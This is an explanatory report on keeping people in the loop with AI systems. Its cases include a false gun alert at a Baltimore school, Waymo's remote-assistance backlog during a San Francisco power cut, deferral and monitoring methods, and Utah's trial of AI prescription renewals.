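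The researchers chose the task because it reliably provoked the error, so 11 out of 15 is not a typical rate. But because the participants worked separately and had different professions, a manager who compared two of their reports could easily have taken matching results as confirmation. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work.

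A second model from another supplier would help only if the two models fail on different cases. A different supplier doesn't guarantee this, so the buyer would have to test how much the models' errors overlap, in the same way as for an AI and a radiologist.

### The gun alert in Baltimore County

People can also recognise an AI's error in time and still fail to prevent its consequences. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old who had been eating a packet of crisps was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert software, which the county's schools use to search security camera images for guns, flagged him.

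A joint statement with the police and a county councilman, Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), gives the official sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a state school safety officer from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
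| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him, according to his account in The Baltimore Banner. They found only the crisp packet.

In a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert said that school safety staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who had received it was told. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* could be read as saying that officials cancelled the alert after the search, but Omnilert's statement and the official timeline both contradict that.

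Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation had no effect. The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone examining the image this way on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

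Three trained people looked at the image and correctly rejected the alert. But Omnilert's own staff had approved the same image moments earlier, which had already sent it to people who could act on it. The later rejection reached those people only as another message. The safety staff knew that the software alert had been cancelled, but by the time the information reached the officers, it had become a report of a person with a weapon.

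Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so cancelling alerts was routine. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that executive staff and the police train twice a year.

Four students sued the school board, the county, Omnilert and several individuals on 17 November 2026. They allege that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on these claims.

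Omnilert's statement about the lawsuit said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The software could enforce much of this by replacing the image on every recipient's screen with a cancellation notice. But if the rule were absolute, reviewers who wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun would stop everybody else from raising the alarm. The district's procedure already provides a check, since an administrator who still has concerns is supposed to call the central safety office, whose staff can explain why they cancelled the alert or look at the image again.

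## Passing cases back to people

An AI component can handle the cases it is likely to get right and pass the rest to a person. Engineers call this deferral. It can save much of the labour while avoiding some of the errors, but it works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and someone competent is free to take them.

### Choosing what to keep

Many components attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer. The developer chooses a threshold by running the component on cases with known answers. When the component is used on new cases, its answer stands if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise the case goes to a person. A higher threshold sends more cases to people and usually lowers the error rate among the rest.

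In this invented example, a component that handled all 10,000 cases would get 500 wrong. People make mistakes on 5% of the cases passed to them.

| Threshold | Cases the AI keeps | AI errors among them | Cases passed to people | Human errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9,000 (90%) | 270 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 50 | 320 |
| 0.90 | 7,000 (70%) | 105 (1.5%) | 3,000 | 150 | 255 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 (40%) | 40 (1.0%) | 6,000 | 300 | 340 |

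The strictest threshold gives the AI its lowest error rate but produces the most errors overall. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 passes another 3,000 cases to people. The AI would have got 65 of those wrong, while people get 150 wrong. A buyer who saw only the error rate among the cases the AI keeps would choose the worst of the three settings.

The 5% is also optimistic if the passed cases are hard for everyone. In the lung trial, for example, the pathologists tended to misread the same samples as the AI.

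### Whether the score can be trusted

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the component is right, so 95% of answers with a score of 0.95 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so its raw scores are not enough to detect failures.

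Developers can correct the scores using cases left out of the component's training data. For a yes-or-no question, the usual corrections change the scores but keep the cases in the same order. A service that passes back the lowest-scoring 30% will therefore pass back the same cases as before.

A confidence score can also be calibrated on average but too high in some conditions. Suppose a camera system gives 1,000 scenes a score of 0.95 and is right on 950 of them, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall. If 900 of the scenes are clear and the system is right on 882 of those, it is right on only 68 of the 100 hazy ones. A pilot flying in haze would get a wrong answer about a third of the time.

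Another approach is to compare each input with the training data and pass back anything too unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training data had no category for dogs, so any label it chooses will be wrong. But a system can also be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. A check for unfamiliar images might pass back every mammogram from a new X-ray machine, even if the software reads them accurately. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue for judging such checks by how well they detect wrong answers.

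### Learning who does better

A technique called learning to defer trains the deferral rule on past answers from both the AI and people, so unlike the previous two methods, it accounts for whether a person would do better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with presenting deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy of people and AI, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a method for training the AI and the deferral rule together. If radiologists did better than the software on one type of image and worse on another, the rule could send them only the first type, even if the software's scores were the same for both.

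*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option. Besides letting the AI decide or sending the case to a person, the rule can send the case to a person along with the AI's answer. This could reduce automation bias, because the rule can hide the answer where seeing it tends to mislead people. The researchers believe they are the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readers' answers, so there is little practical experience with it. The rule also depends on the people whose answers trained it, and may become outdated if they leave or lose practice.

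### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. For a 95% guarantee, a developer might take 999 cases that the component has not seen and whose right answers are known. For each case, the developer uses the component's output to score how badly the right answer fits. The cut-off is the 950th smallest score, because 950 is 95% of (999 + 1). For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the set contains exactly one answer, the component acts on it. Otherwise the case goes to a person.

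The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the new case and the 999 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, however poor the component is.

But the guarantee is an average over all cases, including those that go to people. Out of 10,000 cases, about 500 can have sets that lack the right answer. If 6,000 sets contain a single answer and all 500 failures are among them, the component is wrong on 8.3% of the cases it keeps.

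The average can also hide failures on a rare condition. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so the software could miss every cancer and still meet a 95% guarantee. The developer can calculate a separate cut-off from cancer cases alone. A useful 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 cancers, and a stable cut-off requires many more.

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones, for example after a clinic buys a different scanner or begins to serve an older population. It also doesn't hold after a software update unless the developer recalculates the cut-off, or if the developer treats consecutive video frames from one journey as separate cases. If the "known" answers came from a panel that was sometimes wrong, the guarantee covers agreement with the panel rather than correctness.

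### Confident errors

The main weakness of deferral is that a confidently wrong answer never goes back to a person. In the earlier table, 40 errors remain at the strictest threshold, and no one reviews them. The problem is worse for object detectors, because a detector that misses a pedestrian may produce no detection at all, and so no low score to trigger an alarm.

Researchers have tried to detect these silent failures with runtime monitors, which check a component while it is running. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built one for a lidar detector of road users. The monitor analyses activity inside the detector's neural network over several frames and estimates whether the detector has missed anything in a corridor ahead of the car. They tested it on 6,019 frames from 150 drives. The detector had missed at least one road user in 918 of those frames.

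The monitor rated a frame with a miss as riskier than one without about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking frames by the detector's own confidence was right only 44% of the time, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. To catch 95% of the frames with misses, the monitor had to raise false alarms on 76% of the frames without them. In this test, that meant about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. A car that slowed down or called for help each time would be almost unusable. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and do not claim that it could ensure safety alone.

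Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that compares a detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision model and rejects images where the two do not match. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people when it handled every image. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The detector therefore still missed about one person in six in accepted images.

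With the same threshold, the figure averaged only 34.2% on six unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons and tattoos. A simple comparison with the training data achieved 32.8% on these images and beat the new monitor on sketches and handmade objects, although the paper describes the monitor's lead over older methods as large. In bad weather, which is more relevant to driving, the monitor reached 71.4% and the simple comparison 68.3%.

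Language models can decline to answer, but they have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on difficult factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions and answered 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and answered 26% wrongly, with almost the same number of correct answers. Declining removed most of the errors, but more than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer. The models in both studies are now old, so a service would need to measure its own model.

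### The San Francisco power cut

Deferral also depends on the people who receive the cases. Fortune reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer.

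According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) later gave its account of the day. The city's transport agency replied with records from the emergency services, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

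| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
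| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops were for ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly counts the stops as more than 1,500 separate cars. It also reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 vehicles and that emergency workers moved two more.

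The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The transport agency acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut in its records. The records do show that the overload affected the hotline as well as the remote assistants, so the people trying to clear the stalled cars also had to wait.

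Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo blamed the number of requests. Koopman told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Photographs showed some stalled taxis blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered.

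### What the inquiries found

*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that both of California's driverless taxi regulators looked into the incident. City supervisors held a hearing in March 2026, and US Senator Edward Markey investigated remote assistance across the industry.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That figure is from February, and staffing on the night of the power cut may have been different. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A Waymo manager told the supervisors that the assistants' location made no difference during the power cut.

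A staffing ratio is of little use without knowing how often cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose this. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), Waymo told the supervisors that it could now bring in extra staff more effectively but gave no numbers, and it has added a system for ranking urgent problems.

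Waymo also changed when its cars ask for confirmation. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. These changes address the cause of the backlog more directly than extra staff would, but they let cars cross more dark signals without a human check.

In April 2026 California adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). San Francisco had also asked for compulsory emergency plans that companies would test in joint exercises with the city.

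After stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In August the Public Utilities Commission still approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, 2026).

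### How a backlog grows

A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly comfortable staffing can become inadequate. The operator has 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants. Each car sends one request every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. The resulting 500 requests an hour keep about eight assistants busy and leave 12 free.

Then a power cut raises the rate to three requests per car per hour, or 3,000 an hour in total. Answering them all would take at least 50 assistants. The 20 on duty can answer 1,200, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour.

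The queue cannot keep growing at that rate if each car stops and waits, because a stationary car sends no new requests. About 380 cars would be waiting after 20 minutes. The number would level off at about 600, when most of the fleet is blocking the road and the 400 cars still moving send only 1,200 requests an hour, which is all the assistants can answer. Each stalled car would then wait for about half an hour.

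Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 200 cars stalled, while cutting requests to one per car per hour would clear the queue with the original 20. An operator planning for emergencies therefore needs to know how many cars could need help at once. The average number of requests is a poor guide, because an event that leaves one car needing help often does the same to hundreds of others.

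The same arithmetic applies to a hospital. If a new scanner lowers the AI's confidence on every image, the number of cases passed to radiologists can increase several-fold in one morning, before the hospital has changed the rota to cover the extra work.

### Whether people can still do the work

The person who receives a difficult case may also be out of practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

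Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021, after which the date of each examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
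| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' detection rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less attentive when it is off.

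The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose by 74% between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before. Since randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection, this could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, that the doctors were more rushed, or that they had become less careful with and without AI. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill, though either would have the same effect on a patient examined without the software.

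Aviation has older evidence on which skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand control and instrument scanning had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Deferral usually calls for these mental skills, because the person has to work out what is happening in an unusual situation.

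### Keeping people available and in practice

The simplest way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This gives staff regular practice at spotting rare items and shows how many they miss.

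Keeping people in practice uses some of the labour the AI was meant to save. Suppose a screening service needs 100,000 readings a year and the AI could do 90% of them. If each reader needs 5,000 a year to stay in practice, the remaining 10,000 are enough for only two people. To keep six in practice, the service has to give them another 20,000 readings the AI could have done. Their work also has to include ordinary cases, since readers who see only doubtful images may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

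Spare staff cost money too. In the queue example, keeping 50 assistants on duty all the time would leave about 42 idle on a normal day. An operator could instead train other employees to help in an emergency and pay some of them to be on call. That is cheaper, but a power cut or an earthquake may prevent them from getting to work, and they need regular practice to keep up their skills.

### What the system does while it waits

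However many people are on duty, the system needs a safe default for when nobody answers in time.

| Default | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system can stop out of the way | It blocks a traffic lane, a rail crossing or an ambulance, or it is in flight |
| Continue cautiously | A known rule covers the situation, such as treating a dark signal as a four-way stop | The system has misunderstood the situation |
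| Use a simpler method | A basic sensor or a fixed rule can prevent the worst outcome | The simpler method reacts to harmless things or lacks information |

A car that stops in a live lane as a precaution moves the risk to other people. Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe fallback should exclude such stops, and that a car that needs human help to avoid them may not deserve to be classed as fully driverless in its area. In the Cruise accident, however, the taxi had already stopped, and it made the injuries worse by moving again to pull over.

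Continuing can be just as dangerous. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). A remote assistant can make this worse, as one did with the school bus in Austin.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a simple method that suits a factory robot. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot stops if that distance is shorter than its braking distance. This works without image recognition. The same rule would be too cautious in a car, which must stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for a moving vehicle, because the laser cannot tell the two apart.

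When the AI gives no answer, the default for many medical images can be the old procedure. A mammogram can wait for two radiologists to read it, but a scan for a suspected stroke cannot wait long.

Several driverless car companies told Markey's office that their cars will usually pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. As the report points out, this works only if a car can find a safe place to stop without the help it has just lost. If hundreds of cars lose contact at once, there must also be enough room at the kerb.

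## Handing over in stages and watching performance afterwards

Safe defaults and spare staff limit the harm when an AI component gives no answer. An organisation can limit the harm from wrong answers by handing over responsibility in stages, so that people are still checking the component's work when unexpected faults appear.

### Four stages

| Stage | Who decides | What must be true to move on | What sends the work back |
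|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Experts, as before; the AI's answers go into a log that nobody acts on | The AI stays within agreed limits on local cases, and every answer reaches the right record | Missing or mismatched answers, or an unexplained change in how often the AI flags cases |
| Full human review | An expert, who approves or rejects each AI answer | Enough cases to put a low ceiling on the rate of hazardous errors, and reviewers who still catch planted mistakes | A hazardous error that nobody foresaw, or reviewers who approve planted mistakes |
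| Sampled review | The AI; experts check some cases afterwards | Later outcomes, such as interval cancers, confirm the error rate | A monitored figure outside its limits, new equipment or a new software version |
| Sole decision on a narrow class of cases | The AI, for cases defined in advance | Any wider class of cases starts again at silent running | The same signals, or cases from outside the class getting in |

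Silent running shows how the component performs on local cases, but not how staff respond to its answers. Full review shows how staff respond, but reviewers may be correcting faults that will cause harm once the review stops.

The organisation should set its limits before the first stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on a project may be tempted to accept whatever result it has. Somebody other than the developer should decide when to move to the next stage.

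### Silent running in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent run of Google's software from November 2023 to February 2024. The software read 9,266 mammograms from two London screening services without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set the threshold for each service using data from around 2016.

The researchers could not yet know which cancers the software had missed, so they watched its recall rate. They aimed for a rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first human reader's, with arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. After about two weeks, the software was recalling two to three times as many women as the first reader, and the researchers raised the threshold.

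| Recall rate | Service 1, AI | Service 1, first reader | Service 2, AI | Service 2, first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

After the adjustment, the software only just met the recall target at the first service. At the second, its recall rate was still 5.3 percentage points higher than the reader's.

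Since 2016, the services had introduced a newer model of X-ray machine, and human readers had become more specific, especially at the second service. The mix of women also varied from week to week. The software could still tell cancers from normal images about as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold now flagged too many healthy women.

The retrospective test had used images from the same period as the data used to set the threshold, so it could only confirm that the threshold suited that period. The software recalled 10.9% of women screened on the newer machine and 6.3% of those screened on the older model from the same manufacturer. This difference was a warning, but the newer machine had produced only 4% of the test images, so it raised the overall recall rate by only about 0.2 points.

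Raising the threshold can also cause missed cancers. The silent run could not measure how many, because it recorded only 73 cancers, all found at the screening itself. Matching a recall rate therefore doesn't show that the new threshold is safe.

The researchers also found practical obstacles that a test on stored images would miss. The NHS screening database could not automatically record the software's results, and it required a reason for each recall, which the software does not give. Eight of the nine services they interviewed still used paper to direct the work.

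### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah is testing the later stages on repeat prescriptions. A patient proves their identity to software made by the American company Doctronic and photographs the label of a medicine a doctor has already prescribed. The software checks a national prescription record and asks about side effects, other drugs and new illnesses. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose or start a treatment.

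The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
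| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires only 250 patients in total for the first phase, but news reports gave a larger quota. Fortune (2026) put it at 250 renewals per category of medicine. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes a similar figure as Doctronic's own requirement. The company may have promised more than the state demanded.

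The permitted list has about 190 drugs in at least nine classes. If the quota is 250 renewals for each class, doctors would review at least 2,250, but if it is 250 patients in total, they would review little more than one per drug. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a serious error rate of 1%, 20,000 renewals would include 200 serious errors.

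The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says pain management drugs are also excluded, but the list includes ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen. The laboratory-test exclusion is also less strict than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin even though the memo notes that kidney tests are relevant to people who take it.

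In May 2026 the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. It also proposed asking about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and requiring a recent blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. Utah has since dropped one drug according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, but two according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

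### Pass marks and results

The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. In a second Utah trial, with a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass the first stage about one time in eight.

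Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from a small sample in the pilot's first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72. Doctors agreed with about 66 of those recommendations (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the other six. The software referred the remaining 28 requests to doctors, who considered about nine of those referrals overly cautious.

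Doctronic would therefore have failed Legion's first test. But a second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations and usually sided with the software. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal. According to the state's slides, doctors also agree with the software as often as with each other. If so, even an excellent system could fail a 98% test that relies on one doctor's opinion.

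The 97% figure overstates accuracy, because getting a second opinion on only the disputed cases can only raise the score. Nobody reported a second review of the renewals the first doctor approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information its software had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new kidney disease, the software and the doctor could both approve the same unsafe renewal. In a better test, independent doctors would judge a random sample without seeing the software's answers, check the patients' full records and count only disagreements that could lead to harm.

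Utah has started to do this by grading disagreements by risk. In roughly the first three months, the reported cases ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, and nobody reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It has since begun an independent review.

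### The dispute over moving on

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the trial to be suspended immediately. They had learned of the trial only after the state agreed to it, and they argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and pointed out that it could modify or cancel the trial (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The doctor's approval is a good reason to continue the first phase but not to begin the second, when patients can receive a drug before a doctor has looked at the case.

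Critics also object that the software has access to a record of which drugs a patient has collected, but usually not to their test results or diagnoses. The state replies that pharmacists and online doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It chose not to require full records and recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free video appointment. But it concedes in its memo that full records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

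Doctronic's terms of service were another problem. They disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped some claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. Its slides list updated liability terms among the improvements.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that human review will become "episodic rather than continuous" as the phases advance. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a doctor still had to approve every renewal in October. The trial has therefore produced no evidence yet on how the software performs without that check.

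Utah's newer trials have tighter conditions. Software from Nolla Health can prescribe only eight acne treatments, all applied to the skin. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards. After that, at least 10% are reviewed each month. A doctor chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay.

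### Why rare harms are slow to show

If a screening site sees 80 women with cancer a year and the AI's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%, the expected number of missed cancers rises from 12 to 20 a year. The yearly number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.2, so the eight extra misses amount to 2.5 standard deviations.

A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, which here means 22 misses. Even if sensitivity fell to 75%, the site would reach that number in only about one year in three. It would also have to wait for the missed cancers to be found, which can take until the next screening three years later.

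Combining results from ten sites that use the same software would help detect a fault that affects them all. Together, the sites would expect 120 misses a year with a standard deviation of about 10, so a rise to 200 would be obvious. But if only one site has a fault, such as a badly adjusted X-ray machine, its eight extra misses would be too few to notice in the total. A programme therefore needs to look at both combined and local results.

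Differences between groups of patients take even longer to detect. The researchers who tested Google's software estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points for one group takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A site that sees 500 women a year from one ethnic group would need 20 to 30 years.

Reviewing a random sample of cases often misses rare errors, though it is much better at finding common ones. Suppose the software reports 6,000 women a year as normal and six of them have cancer. If a radiologist rereads the images of a random 10% of these women, the sample will include none of the six in more than half of all years.

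Some evidence also disappears as the handover progresses. While a radiologist reads the same images as the AI, a cancer that only the radiologist spots shows within weeks that the AI missed it. Once the AI works alone, the same cancer may not be found until the woman notices a lump.

### Faster signals and a control chart

Because outcomes arrive so late, a service has to watch other signals as well.

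| Signal | When it arrives | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Within days | A large shift in scores, for example after a change of equipment | A fall in the number of cancers found |
| Distribution of scores | Within days | Changes too small to alter the recall rate much | Whether the change is harmful |
| Hidden test cases with known answers | The same day | Broken software or an unannounced change to it | Problems with new equipment, if the test images are old |
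| Cancers found after a normal result | Months or years later | Actual misses | Small changes at one site |

A control chart helps staff distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. They plot the same figure every month and investigate when it falls outside limits calculated from normal performance. Suppose a site screens 800 women a month and its software normally flags 6%. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 800), or 0.84 percentage points. Limits set three standard deviations either side of 6% are therefore 3.5% and 8.5%.

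| Month | Women flagged, of 800 | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45 | 5.6% | Within limits |
| February | 55 | 6.9% | Within limits |
| March | 41 | 5.1% | Within limits |
| April, after a new X-ray machine arrives | 84 | 10.5% | Investigate |

A shift as large as the one in London would almost certainly trigger this chart in the first month. But the chart is of little use for detecting missed cancers. Only about six of the 800 women have cancer, and the software normally flags five of them. If it stopped flagging cancers altogether, the rate would fall from 6% to about 5.4%, which is within the normal monthly variation.

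The limits are also based on the assumption that the mix of women is similar every month, but a month with many first-time attenders can have a higher rate without any fault in the software. A site can reduce such false alarms by charting first-time attenders separately or by basing the limits on its own past variation.

The distribution of scores can give an earlier warning than the recall rate, which depends only on how many scores cross one threshold. If the typical score of a healthy woman starts to rise, staff can investigate before many more women cross the threshold. They still have to find out whether the software has become less accurate or the group of women being screened has changed.

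Hidden test cases measure sensitivity directly, but software that does not learn during use normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. A stored image from 2016 therefore cannot show how the software handles images from a machine installed last week, so the service has to keep adding recent cases with confirmed outcomes. Hidden cases can also test the human reviewers, just as airports test screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons. A service could plant a wrong AI answer and see whether the doctor rejects it, with a safeguard to stop the answer from reaching a patient.

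### Vara's certification

In September 2026 Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Each remaining examination is still read by at least one radiologist, and the certification covers only organised screening, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. National guidelines must also permit this use. In 2018 the FDA authorised software to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician.

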